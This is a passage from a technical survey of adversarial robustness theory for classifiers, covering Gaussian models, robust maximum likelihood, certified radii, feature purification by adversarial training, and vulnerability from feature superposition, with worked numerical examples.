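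With C = 800, the attack in the two-signal example multiplies deviations in x1 by 800/799 and deviations in x2 by 2. The excess loss is 0.0025 + 3 ≈ 3.00. If the same total variance were split equally between the coordinates, the excess loss would be only 0.01. The theorem's second part is that equal variances give the smallest excess loss for a given total variance, because each term in the sum is a convex function of its variance.

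The gap between 3.00 and 0.01 overstates the effect, because the same penalty, C = 800, leads to changes of different sizes in the two cases. The adversary's typical change has length 0.05 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second. If the typical length were also 0.05 in the second case, the excess loss there would be about 0.20, and the excess loss with unequal variances would still be about 15 times as large.

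A more serious problem is that μ does not appear in the formula. A third input coordinate of pure noise with standard deviation 0.05 would add another 3.00 to the excess loss, even though the classifier would give it zero weight and changing it could not alter a prediction. A mismatch can therefore occur in directions that carry no information about the label, although Ilyas and colleagues write that it "corresponds precisely" to the existence of non-robust features. The theorem measures how easily an adversary can make inputs look improbable, which is related to, but not the same as, how easily it can get them misclassified.

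### What robust maximum likelihood learns

The second theorem gives the μ and Σ that minimise the loss when the adversary has a budget. The learned mean is still the true mean. The learned covariance is

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that falls as the budget rises. So training blends the true covariance with one that treats all directions alike.

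The formula is easier to read one coordinate at a time. The learned standard deviation is σ_i + a_i, where a_i is the typical size of the attack on that coordinate and satisfies

a_i·(σ_i + a_i) = 1/λ

If coordinate i has almost no noise, a_i is close to 1/√λ. If it is very noisy, a_i is close to 1/(λσ_i), which is much smaller. Robust training therefore adds the most uncertainty to the least noisy coordinates.

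With 1/λ = 0.25, for example, the variance of x1 rises from 1 to 1.457 and that of x2 from 0.0025 to 0.276. The weights change from 1 and 80 to 1/1.457 = 0.69 and 0.2/0.276 = 0.72. The resulting classifier has a standard accuracy of 88.7% and a robust accuracy of 80.1% at a budget of 0.25. It is almost the same classifier that adversarial training with the simple correlation loss produced for this example.

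The budget that corresponds to 1/λ = 0.25 is larger than 0.25, however. The squares of the a_i add up to the squared budget, which here gives a budget of 0.52. For a budget of 0.25, 1/λ is about 0.07 and the weights are 0.88 and 2.36. The resulting classifier has 93.6% standard accuracy and 79.2% robust accuracy. (In parts of the appendix, ε stands for the squared length of the attack. The numbers here use the length.)

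The first of the theorem's three conditions is that Σ is diagonal and the learner considers only diagonal covariances. This is a mild restriction against an ℓ2 adversary, because rotating the data can make Σ diagonal without changing ℓ2 lengths.

A bigger simplification concerns the adversary, which in the original problem changes every input by a length of ε. Ilyas and colleagues instead let it pick one diagonal matrix M and add Mv to each input, requiring only that the root mean square length of Mv equal ε. They show that the two versions agree in the limit of many dimensions, where the length of Mv hardly varies between inputs. In the two-dimensional example it varies a great deal, and at ε = 0.25 about a third of the inputs receive a larger change than the original problem allows.

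The last condition is that the budget is below the smallest standard deviation, which is 0.05 in the example. The appendix proves the formula only for such budgets, but this limit is probably a by-product of the proof. The proof uses it to exclude matrices M with a negative entry, which would move some inputs closer to their class mean. The worst attack never has such an entry, since reversing its sign would raise the loss without changing the length.

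Ilyas and colleagues also show that ordinary adversarial training reaches this solution. The loss is convex in Σ⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹μ, and by Danskin's theorem the gradient computed at the worst attack is a valid gradient for the whole problem.

### Gradients that point towards the other class

Tsipras and colleagues observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people, and the third theorem offers an explanation. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector, and one can compare its direction with μ, the direction from one class to the other.

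Let κ be the largest variance divided by the smallest. For the least favourable μ, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and μ is 2√κ/(1 + κ). The blended covariance has a smaller κ than the true one, so this worst-case angle is smaller. In the example, when 1/λ = 0.25, κ falls from 400 to 5.3 and the worst-case angle falls from 84 degrees to 43. For the example's actual μ, the angle falls from 78 degrees to 35.

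In this model the result holds for every μ, though Ilyas and colleagues state it only for the worst μ. The blending formula keeps the variances in the same order and multiplies smaller variances by larger factors, so the weights always become more even relative to μ.

### The best possible robust classifier

Robust maximum likelihood does not directly optimize robust accuracy. Its adversary pushes each input away from its own class mean, so an input already far on the correct side moves even further from the boundary, which would not help a real attacker.

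Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the exact optimum for any Σ and any norm, simplifying an earlier theorem by Bhagoji and others. The adversary's best strategy is to shift each whole class towards the other by a fixed vector z, the allowed shift that minimizes the Mahalanobis length of μ − z. The best classifier of any form is linear with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and its robust accuracy is Φ of that minimum length.

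In the two-signal example, the adversary's best shift is z = (0.154, 0.197). It uses most of its budget to lower the class average of x2 from 0.2 to 0.003, and the rest to lower the class average of x1 from 1 to 0.846. The remaining signal is 0.848 standard deviations, so the highest possible robust accuracy is 80.2%.

| Classifier | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
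|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 80 | 99.998% | 23.3% |
| Robust, 1/λ = 0.07 | 0.88 | 2.36 | 93.6% | 79.2% |
| Robust, 1/λ = 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 88.7% | 80.1% |
| Best possible | 0.85 | 1.09 | 89.5% | 80.2% |

For an ℓ2 adversary, the optimal weights have a simple form. Working through the minimisation gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

for some τ that grows with the budget, as long as the budget is less than the length of μ. In the example, τ is 0.18. The best robust classifier is therefore the ordinary one for data with extra noise of variance τ in every direction. This supports the main idea of the second theorem, which also blends Σ with the identity, although the exact amount of blending differs. At the example's own budget, the theorem's formula blends too little and loses one point of robust accuracy.

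### When standard training already finds the robust direction

If all variances are equal, adding τ to each only rescales the weights, so standard training and robust training against an ℓ2 adversary give the same classifier. More generally, the formula shows that the two agree exactly when μ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σμ points in the same direction as μ. Unequal variances therefore cause a conflict only if the class difference is spread over directions with different amounts of noise.

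Suppose that x2 in the example had a standard deviation of 1, like x1. The best weights would be (1, 0.2) with or without an adversary, and accuracy would fall from 84.6% to 77.9% under attack. x2 would still be a useful, non-robust feature by the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, because its class average of 0.2 is below the budget of 0.25. Yet the best robust classifier would give it the same relative weight as the standard one. So the presence of non-robust features doesn't imply a mismatch between the two distances, or vice versa.

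All this depends on the ℓ2 norm. Even when all variances are equal, an ℓ∞ adversary can erase a signal that is spread thinly over many coordinates.

The conflict is also avoidable for some non-Gaussian data. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two perfectly separable classes in which training with any standard loss gives an accurate but fragile boundary. Robust training on the same data ignores the fragile coordinate and finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

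### Limited training data

With limited training data, adversarial training can matter even when the variances are equal. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi worked out the exact standard and robust accuracy of adversarially trained linear classifiers when the number of training examples n and the number of coordinates d are both large and have a fixed ratio. In simulations with 400 coordinates, gradient descent closely matched their predictions.

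Their results for equal variances and an ℓ2 adversary depend on whether some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack. If one exists, adversarial training doesn't change standard accuracy. Gradient descent then converges to the direction that keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary, and an ℓ2 attack brings every example closer by the same distance, so the best direction stays the same. If no such classifier exists, adversarial training improved standard accuracy in all of their examples. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy when such a classifier exists. When none exists, it raises standard accuracy at small attack budgets and lowers it at large ones.

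Adversarial training is not needed for the ℓ2 case, though. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared it with using the average of y·x over the training set as the weights, and averaging had slightly better robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks. With noise of variance 1, a mean of length 1 and twice as many examples as coordinates, averaging gets 79.3% standard accuracy and 71.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. With unlimited data, it would get 84.1% and 77.3%. Against ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training did better once the budget was large enough.

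They extended the theory to unequal variances only for the case where μ is an eigenvector of Σ. For an ℓ2 adversary, standard and robust training agree given unlimited data exactly when this condition holds. Their results therefore don't cover cases like the two-signal example, where Σμ = (1, 0.0005) points in a different direction from μ = (1, 0.2).

Dan and colleagues make no such assumption. They estimate μ and Σ from the training data, put the estimates into the formula for the best robust classifier, and bound how far the result falls short of the optimum. Up to constants, the shortfall in robust accuracy is at most

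r·e^(−r²/8)·d/n

where r is twice the Mahalanobis length of μ − z. They also prove that no method can do substantially better. Without an adversary, r is 8.25 in the two-signal example. At a budget of 0.25 it is 1.70, which makes the bound about 700 times larger. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n in both cases, but robust training starts from a much worse position because the adversary has removed most of the signal.

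### How the weights change during training

The results so far describe where training ends, while *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) describes how the model changes during training. It studies a linear score trained on a mixture of two Gaussian classes by stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses one new example and its worst ℓ2 attack. The classes may have any means of bounded length, and their covariances may differ as long as they share eigenvectors.

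As the dimension grows, the random path of training converges to the solution of a system of differential equations that track the weights along each eigenvector. The attack affects these equations partly through the length of the weight vector. One of its effects is extra *weight decay* (the standard penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero). The amount of extra decay changes during training.

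Sabelli proves a closer equivalence for a simpler problem, linear regression with a single Gaussian class, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class. Up to constant factors, the loss under adversarial training behaves like that of standard training with a changing learning rate and a changing amount of weight decay. If training converges, the final weights solve a *ridge regression*, which amounts to adding a constant to the variance in every direction before solving the usual problem. The best robust classifier for Gaussian classes adds τ in the same way. The equivalence has not been proved for classification, but the resemblance suggests that the blending is not specific to maximum likelihood.

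Sabelli also found that in noiseless regression, standard training with a suitable constant learning rate moves steadily closer to the best weights, whereas no constant learning rate guarantees this under adversarial training.

### Certificates from fitted Gaussians

If the classes are Gaussian, one can calculate how far each input is from a wrong answer. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, do this for any number of classes, each with its own mean and covariance. Their classifier picks the class with the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to the input, after adjusting for how spread out and how common each class is. They compute a radius from each input and prove that no ℓ2 change shorter than that radius alters the answer.

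When two classes share a covariance, this radius is exactly the distance from the input to the boundary. At the average input of the two-signal example, it is 17/80 ≈ 0.21, slightly below the budget of 0.25. Only 23.3% of inputs are both correctly classified and certified at that budget. This equals the robust accuracy of the maximum-likelihood classifier, because the certificate applies to that same classifier and measures its vulnerability without reducing it. Replacing Σ with Σ + 0.18·I in the classifier would raise the certified share to 80.2%.

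Emmanouilidis and colleagues also show that a robust classifier exists if few inputs of one class fall inside an ellipsoid around another, after each ellipsoid is expanded by twice the budget. Their formula divides the expansion by the smallest standard deviation in any direction. In the example, the expansion is 0.5/0.05 = 10 standard deviations, while the class means are only 8.25 apart. The condition therefore gives no guarantee at a budget of 0.25, even though a classifier with 80.2% robust accuracy exists. As with the first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues, the direction with the least noise determines the result whether or not the classes differ along it.

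The pixels of photographs are far from Gaussian, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues first pass each image through an *encoder*, a network already trained to turn images into lists of numbers. They prove that certified accuracy falls only gradually if the encoder's outputs are close to, but not exactly, a Gaussian mixture. They report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that is competitive with or better than that of earlier methods. The guarantee for the original image also depends on how much the encoder can magnify a small change to the pixels. A signal with plenty of noise in the encoder's output can still be fragile if a tiny change to the image shifts the signal a lot.

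## Feature purification: adversarial training as the removal of dense mixtures

In the linear and Gaussian models, a classifier becomes fragile because the data contain a fragile signal that helps predict the label. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes another cause. In its model, every signal the network needs is robust, and standard training learns all of them. But standard training also adds to each neuron a faint sum of thousands of other signals, called a *dense mixture*. The mixture hardly affects ordinary inputs, but an adversary can exploit it. Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the rest of the neuron almost unchanged, a process the paper calls feature purification.

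### Inputs built from a few of many directions

The model generates each input as

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M, written M₁ to M_d, are d perpendicular unit vectors. The vector z holds a coefficient for each column, and ξ is noise. For any one input, only about k of the d coefficients are nonzero, where k is much smaller than d. This is the *sparse coding* model, which Microsoft Research, in its account of the work, describes as widely used for images and text. In a photograph, the columns might represent short edges at particular places and angles, with only a few appearing in any one picture.

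The coefficients are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The nonzero ones have sizes between 1/√k and 1, and most are near the lower end, so the signal Mz has a length of about 1. The noise may be as long as the signal, but it spreads over all the directions and adds little to any one of them. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients. The weights are similar in size, so every direction that is present helps determine the label.

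The learner is a network with one hidden layer. Slightly simplified, its score is

f(x) = Σ_i [ ReLU(w_iᵀx − b) − ReLU(−w_iᵀx − b) ]

where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron i has its own weights w_i and ignores an input unless w_iᵀx is larger in size than the threshold b. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, starting from small random values.

For example, let d = 10,000, and let each input combine exactly 25 randomly chosen directions, each with a coefficient of 0.2 or −0.2. There is no noise, and the label is the sign of the sum S of the coefficients. Every input then has length 1, and S has a typical size of 1 and never exceeds 5.

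### Where the mixture comes from

A gradient step adds to each neuron a small multiple of y·x, averaged over the inputs to which the neuron responds. Early in training, each neuron responds to all kinds of inputs. The average of y·x over all inputs is an equally weighted sum of all 10,000 directions, because each direction is slightly correlated with the label. Every neuron therefore moves slightly in the direction of this sum.

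Neurons then specialise. A neuron's random starting weights favour some direction M_j slightly, and training amplifies the advantage until the neuron responds only when M_j is present. Even then it keeps collecting the other directions. M_j is present in every input to which the neuron responds, while any other direction is present in only about k/d of them. When they are present, M_j and the other direction agree with the label equally well on average. Each other direction therefore receives about k/d as much weight as M_j, which is 0.0025 in the example:

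w = M_j + 0.0025 · (sum of all the other directions)

The second part is the dense mixture. Each of its 9,999 entries is tiny, but together they have a Euclidean length of 0.25.

The unit vector u points equally along all 10,000 directions. An ordinary input projects only S/100, or about 0.01, onto u because it uses so few directions, while a perturbation of length 0.5 along u projects 0.5. Through a mixture of length 0.25 along u, the ordinary input changes the neuron's input by about 0.0025 and the perturbation changes it by 0.125. The neuron's own direction contributes 0.2, so the mixture is negligible on ordinary inputs but large under attack.

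The perturbation changes each coefficient by only 0.005. Random noise of the same total length would have a component of only about 0.005 along u, which fits the early finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random changes do far less damage than chosen ones. Microsoft Research reports that perturbations computed for standard networks are dense and look like random noise.

The dense direction meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Scaled to variance one, it is the feature S, which has usefulness 0.806 and, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, robust usefulness 0.806 − 5 = −4.19. The pooled weak coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues are also useful and non-robust, but they hold information that the strong coordinate lacks. Here the dense direction is the sum of the directions that the neurons detect individually, so removing it from the neurons loses no information. This is close to the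 entanglement of robust and fragile features that Springer and colleagues tested for.

The example also reproduces the experiment with wrong labels. Suppose an adversary moves every input by 0.06 along u, against its label, and then swaps the label. This shifts the sum of the coefficients by 6, and since S never exceeds 5, the sum always takes the sign of the new label. A linear classifier trained on these inputs learns to add up the coefficients, and it classifies every unaltered input correctly even though every training label was wrong. A classifier that ignored small coefficients would learn the opposite rule from the same data, because the 25 large ones still indicate the old label.

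### Why the thresholds matter

Three classifiers agree on every ordinary input in the example. The first adds up all the coefficients. The second is a network with one neuron for each direction, a threshold of 0.1 and the dense mixture in each neuron. The third is the same network without the mixtures, so it subtracts 0.1 from the size of each coefficient and adds up whatever is left. The table gives their accuracy against an ℓ2 adversary.

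| Classifier | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Network with dense mixtures | 100% | 100% | 42.4% |
| Network without mixtures | 100% | 100% | 69.0% |

If the adversary moves each of the 10,000 coefficients by 0.0005, the plain sum shifts by 5. The same attack barely changes the purified network's output, because the threshold removes the changes to coefficients that were zero. The adversary has to change the 25 nonzero coefficients instead, and a budget of 0.05 shifts their sum by at most 0.25.

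The mixtures partly undo this protection. A change to an absent direction still cannot activate that direction's own neuron, but it slightly changes the input to the 25 neurons that are already active. A unit of budget can move the score by 8.2 with the mixtures, compared with 5 without them.

The difference is larger in higher dimensions. When there are a million directions and each input contains 225 of them, the network with mixtures is about 6% accurate under a perturbation budget of 0.02, while the network without them is about 50% accurate.

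### How adversarial training removes the mixture

The theory uses a one-step attack, the *fast gradient method*, which moves the input by the full budget along the direction in which the score changes fastest. For the network with mixtures, this direction lies partly along the 25 directions present in the input and is partly spread over all the others. The spread-out part makes up 58% of the squared length in the small example and 91% in the larger one.

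Training on the attacked input adds a multiple of y·(x + δ) to the weights of each active neuron, where δ is the attack's change to the input x. Since δ points against the label, the term y·δ subtracts the directions the attack used. Each step therefore removes some of the neuron's mixture, while ordinary data still add a little. In the small example, with an attack budget of 0.05, the subtraction is initially about five times as strong as the addition.

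As the mixture shrinks, the attack points less along it and more along the directions that are actually present, so the subtraction weakens until the two effects balance. A rough calculation, which ignores that the loss gives more weight to uncertain inputs, puts the balance at about 0.0002 per direction, less than a tenth of the original 0.0025. The attack also subtracts some of the neuron's own direction M_j, but the ordinary data replace it faster than the attack removes it.

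Purification hardly changes the neuron's direction, although it raises accuracy under attack from 42.4% to 69.0%. A vector consisting of M_j and a perpendicular mixture of length 0.25 makes an angle of 14 degrees with M_j, so removing the mixture completely would rotate the neuron's weights by 14 degrees.

### The theorems

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent on the network behaves like this when d is large. Their first result concerns standard training from small random weights. With enough neurons and training examples, the network classifies almost every ordinary input correctly, yet almost every input has a small perturbation that makes the answer wrong. Accuracy under attack tends to zero as d grows, even with unlimited data and the penalty on large weights.

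Microsoft Research describes two schools of thought about network complexity. One holds that large networks are fragile because they fit the data in an overly complicated way, and the other that robustness requires complexity that simple models lack. In the theorem, overfitting can't explain the network's fragility, because the network predicts new inputs almost perfectly.

The second theorem covers adversarial training that starts from the weights produced by standard training. It proves that, although training uses only the one-step attack, the resulting network withstands *every* perturbation of the same length on almost every input, which is more than an experiment could establish.

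The worked example shows why one gradient step can be enough. At a budget of 0.05, no allowed change to the input can switch any of the network's neurons on or off, so the score is linear over the inputs the adversary can reach. A single gradient step is the strongest possible attack on a linear function. Deep networks are far less linear, and Mądry and colleagues found that training them against a one-step attack can leave them vulnerable to PGD.

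The perturbation in the second theorem has length slightly below 1/√k, the size of the smallest nonzero coefficient. A perturbation longer than 1/√k could create a coefficient that looks real or erase an existing one. A shorter one can still change the k nonzero coefficients, and a change of length τ shifts their sum by up to τ√k. The sum has a typical size of 1, so the purified network fails once τ approaches 1/√k.

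The network with mixtures can fail at a smaller perturbation. Each of the k active neurons has a mixture whose entries are k/d, so a perturbation of size τ along the dense direction shifts the score by about τk²/√d. This shift reaches 1 when τ is about √d/k². Standard training is more fragile than adversarial training only if √d/k² is smaller than 1/√k, which requires k to be larger than the cube root of d.

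This agrees with the range in which Allen-Zhu and Li prove the gap for ℓ2 perturbations, k between d^0.3334 and d^0.3999. When inputs are sparser, the adversary does better by changing the directions that are present than by using the mixtures, so removing the mixtures gains little. The upper limit seems to be a condition of the proof, since the mixtures stay shorter than the neuron's own direction up to k = √d.

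The rough formulas also imply that the gap is modest at realistic sizes. The ratio between the two budgets is k^1.5/√d, which is at most about d^0.1 within the proven range. That limit is about 2.5 for 10,000 directions and 4 for a million. The jump in accuracy under attack that the theorems describe, from almost 0% to almost 100%, appears only when d is enormous.

Every neuron's mixture depends on the same average of label times input, so two networks with different random starting weights learn nearly the same mixture. A perturbation computed for one network therefore also fools the other, as in the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues.

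### Why simpler models cannot do it

The third theorem is a lower bound. No training algorithm can make linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials or the network's own neural tangent kernel resist perturbations that the adversarially trained network withstands. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for polynomials and the kernel against an ℓ∞ adversary, so the result is separate from the ℓ2 gap between standard and adversarial training.

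The linear case follows from Goh's formula, under which a linear feature is robust only if the average of label times score exceeds the budget times the length of the weights. That average is at most the length of the weights times the length of E[y·x], the average of label times input. In the example, E[y·x] has an entry of 0.00008 for each of the 10,000 directions, so its length is 0.008. Every linear feature of this data is non-robust at any ℓ2 budget above 0.008, but the thresholded network still classifies every input correctly at a budget of 0.01.

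A polynomial can act somewhat like a threshold. The sum of the cubes of the coefficients, a polynomial of degree three, barely changes when an adversary moves thousands of zero coefficients by 0.0005, because the cube of 0.0005 is tiny. Every nonzero coefficient in the example has the same size, so the sum of cubes has the same sign as the plain sum. This low-degree polynomial would therefore be both accurate and fairly robust.

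The sum of cubes stops working once the coefficients vary in size, which is why the assumption that they range from 1/√k to 1 matters. Suppose one coefficient is 1 and the others are each ±0.2 and sum to −1.8. The total is −0.8, so the label is −1, but the sum of cubes is 1 − 0.072, which is positive. The function applied to each coefficient must be nearly proportional to it between 0.2 and 1 for accuracy, and flat near zero for robustness. A low-degree polynomial cannot bend that sharply, but a ReLU with a threshold can.

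A network in the tangent kernel regime also has thresholds, but its weights barely move during training, so each threshold applies to a random combination of all the directions M_j. No neuron specialises in one direction, so none can filter out small changes in the others. The robust classifier depends on learning the individual directions, which requires the weights to move far from their initial values.

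The second and third theorems together support the view that robustness needs a complex model. The first theorem shows that the complex model does not become robust by itself.

### Experiments on real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-34. They compared each neuron's weights at random initialisation, after standard training, and after adversarial training that continued from the standard weights. For each layer, they measured how closely these weight vectors point in the same direction.

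Standard training moved the weights far from their starting values, as expected of a network that learns features. Adversarial training then moved them much less, and they still pointed in largely the same direction, although robust accuracy rose from almost zero to a substantial level. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that standard training already discovers most of what a robust network needs, and that adversarial training purifies each feature with a small local change.

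Pictures of the features support this. Microsoft Research shows what individual neurons in a deep residual network respond to before and after adversarial training, and the pictures are visibly cleaner afterwards. The perturbations that fool the standard network look like noise, while those that fool the adversarially trained one are "more pure", with structure that a person can recognise. The theory predicts both changes, since an adversary who can no longer use the mixtures has to alter the features themselves.

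The similarity of the weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because adversarial training began from the standard weights. Gradient descent usually stays near its starting point if there is a good solution nearby, so the weights could be similar even if a network trained adversarially from scratch would learn quite different features. A stronger test would be to train a second network adversarially from random weights and look for neurons that match those of the standard network.

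Similar weights also need not mean similar features. In the theory itself, a neuron that an adversary can exploit and one that resists attack differ by a 14-degree rotation. A small change in thousands of weights could add a new response just as easily as remove an unwanted one, and the angle alone doesn't show which happened.

### Does adversarial training really leave the set of features alone?

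The strong version of the claim is that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes existing ones. This is plausible in the sparse coding model because standard training has already found every direction M_j, which leaves no new ones to learn. Each direction also has its own dimension, so the network doesn't have to discard any to make room.

Networks can discard features when they have more features to represent than dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) compares standard training with adversarial training against ℓ2 perturbations in small models of this kind. Each feature is absent from most inputs, and the effect of adversarial training depended on how sparse the features were. When the probability of absence was between 0.78 and 0.90, the adversarially trained model consistently dropped more features than the standard one. At 0.7 or below,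 both models dropped most features, and at 0.98 or above both kept all of them.

The strong version also fits poorly with the loss of shared features that Wei and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, and with the kernel changes that Tsilivis and Kempe tracked. In a later theoretical model in which images are made up of patches, adversarial training makes robust features grow as well as cleaning them.

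Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use dense mixtures to argue that adversarial training fails to learn some features. In their data model, each class has two features. Of the images in a class, 60% contain both features, 20% contain only the first and 20% contain only the second. If the network has learned the first feature, learning the second always reduces the error on unaltered images, because the network can then recognise the 20% with only the second.

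A newly learned feature makes the network easier to attack because adversarial training has not yet purified it. The feature brings a large dense mixture, which the adversary can use on the 60% of images that contain both features. Zhou and Pei measure error as one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In their example, learning the second feature lowers the average error by 0.040 through the images that contain only that feature and raises it by 0.186 through the images that contain both. The total error rises, so adversarial training does not favor learning the feature.

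The argument depends heavily on how large the new mixture is. In the example, an attack through the second feature's mixture is 2.7 times as strong as one through the first feature's. If the two were equally strong, the same formula would give a reduction of 0.105 from the first group and 0.015 from the second, and learning the second feature would be worthwhile. The obstacle is therefore temporary, and a network could get past it by learning the second feature before the attacks began. Zhou and Pei also describe k as the number of image classes, but in the original theory k is the number of directions present in an input, so their estimate of the mixture's size does not apply directly to photographs.

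This helps reconcile the two positions. Allen-Zhu and Li's second theorem starts from a network that already has all its features from standard training, so only purification remains. Adversarial training from scratch has to learn and purify features at the same time. Zhou and Pei conclude that standard training can help adversarial training, and they propose using a standard network's predictions to guide an adversarially trained one.

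### Limits of the model

The model's most important limitation is that it does not explain why real networks lose standard accuracy under adversarial training. In the model, both standard and adversarial training reach nearly perfect standard accuracy, because the dense mixtures carry no information that the purified neurons lack. The theory could be combined with the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, but its theorems do not cover the kind of data that model assumes.

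The label rule is also simple. Each direction counts toward one class with a fixed weight, so a network needs only to detect the directions and add up their weighted contributions. One hidden layer is enough for this. Classifying photographs takes more layers in practice, because the meaning of an edge depends on the edges around it and a classifier has to combine parts into objects.

In a deeper network, the directions that matter to a later layer are outputs of earlier layers, so a mixture in the first layer would disturb the inputs of every layer above it. Microsoft Research mentions, as a subject for future work, a possible "hierarchical feature purification" in which training would clean the layers in sequence. The experiments on AlexNet and ResNet-34 suggest that similar changes happen at several depths, but there is no theorem for deep networks.

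Because the directions are assumed to be perpendicular, a neuron aligned with M_j does not respond to any other direction unless training adds a response. If there were more directions than dimensions, every neuron would have to respond a little to directions other than its own, and training could not remove all of that interference.

Finally, the mixtures are dense in the theory because every direction is about equally common and equally related to the label, but they may not be dense in real networks. Microsoft Research calls the findings "very provisional" for this kind of reason, noting that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity. The fragile part of a real neuron may therefore be structured too. If it consisted of a few related patterns, such as the texture that usually accompanies a shape, it would be harder to distinguish from the feature itself, and an adversary's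 perturbation would not have to look like noise.

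## Interference between features that share dimensions

The theory of feature purification assumes that every direction in the data has its own dimension, but real networks often have too few dimensions for this. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from a last hidden layer of 512 units, so the directions it uses for the classes can't all be perpendicular. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. The features' directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly changes the values the network reads for others, an effect called *interference*.

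### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

Two features can share a single dimension. Suppose x1 and x2 are never negative, and a network stores them as the number h = x1 − x2. It reads x1 back as ReLU(h) and x2 as ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact when at most one of the features is nonzero, so this method works well for sparse features, which are zero on most inputs. Researchers call it *antipodal* superposition because the two features point in opposite directions.

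With more features, the overlaps become smaller and more numerous. If 100 unit vectors are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2 or −0.2. When one feature is present with a value of 1, the network reads it as 1 and each of the 99 absent features as about 0.2 or −0.2. It can remove these false readings by subtracting a threshold of 0.3 and applying a ReLU.

An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 can still switch on an absent feature. It raises that feature's own value by 0.11 and changes each of the other 99 features by 0.022, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative. Each of these 99 changes adds only 0.0045 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.45. The total shift is about 0.56, enough to pass the threshold whichever feature was present. Using the whole budget on the target feature's own value would raise its reading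 by only 0.25, and a random change of the same length would typically move it by about 0.06.

The largest possible shift is the budget times the Euclidean norm of the target's vector of overlaps, which includes its overlap of 1 with itself. When the directions are spread evenly, the squared norm equals the number of features per dimension. That number is 5 here, so superposition multiplies the adversary's effect by √5, or about 2.2.

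The fragility is in the network's reading, not in the input. Suppose the label indicates whether the target feature is present. Under this attack, the rule "present if above 0.5" is always right when applied to the feature's actual value. Applied to the network's reading, the rule fails on every input where the feature is present, because the adversary can lower the reading from 1 to 0.44. Both the value and the reading are features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, but only the value is robust.

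### Experiments with controlled superposition

Elhage and colleagues introduced a small model of this kind in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022. The model's vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the norm of the attacks was 80% of the input's norm.

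In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. They varied the probability that a feature is present from 100% down to 10%, because networks use more superposition when features are sparser. They attacked the networks by adding a little noise to the input, then taking one gradient step with a budget of 10% of the average input length.

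Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for one dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the 30 versions were not trained on the same problem. Gorton and Lewis argue that this would, if anything, hide the effect, because an input with fewer active features gives the adversary fewer open ReLUs to exploit.

Training the networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs reduced both superposition and vulnerability at a given sparsity. In one pair of networks examined closely, the average overlap was about half as large after adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

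Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the experiment with mislabelled images. The small case supports this only for random target labels. If each of the 100 features stands for one class, a budget of about 0.35 is enough to make a chosen wrong class the network's strongest output, compared with 0.71 if every feature had its own dimension. The altered input still has its old feature at about 0.9, with the target feature now at about 0.1.

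With random targets, a new classifier can learn the correct classes from the small rise in the target feature. When a fixed rule assigns the targets, the original class's feature also predicts the new label and is nine times as strong. A simple classifier would then learn the wrong classes and fail on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues did not, so this simple kind of interference can't explain their result.

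### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used classification instead of reconstruction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes k class scores. Because the rule that determines the true label is known, they could recompute the label after every attack and count only the attacks that changed the network's answer but not the true label.

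For an attack from class s to class t, the best ℓ2 change is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W_e maps the input into the m dimensions and w_s and w_t are the directions that score the two classes. The adversary changes each input number according to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions. The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.97 with this formula. That is unsurprising, since PGD follows the gradient and the gradient of a linear network has exactly this form.

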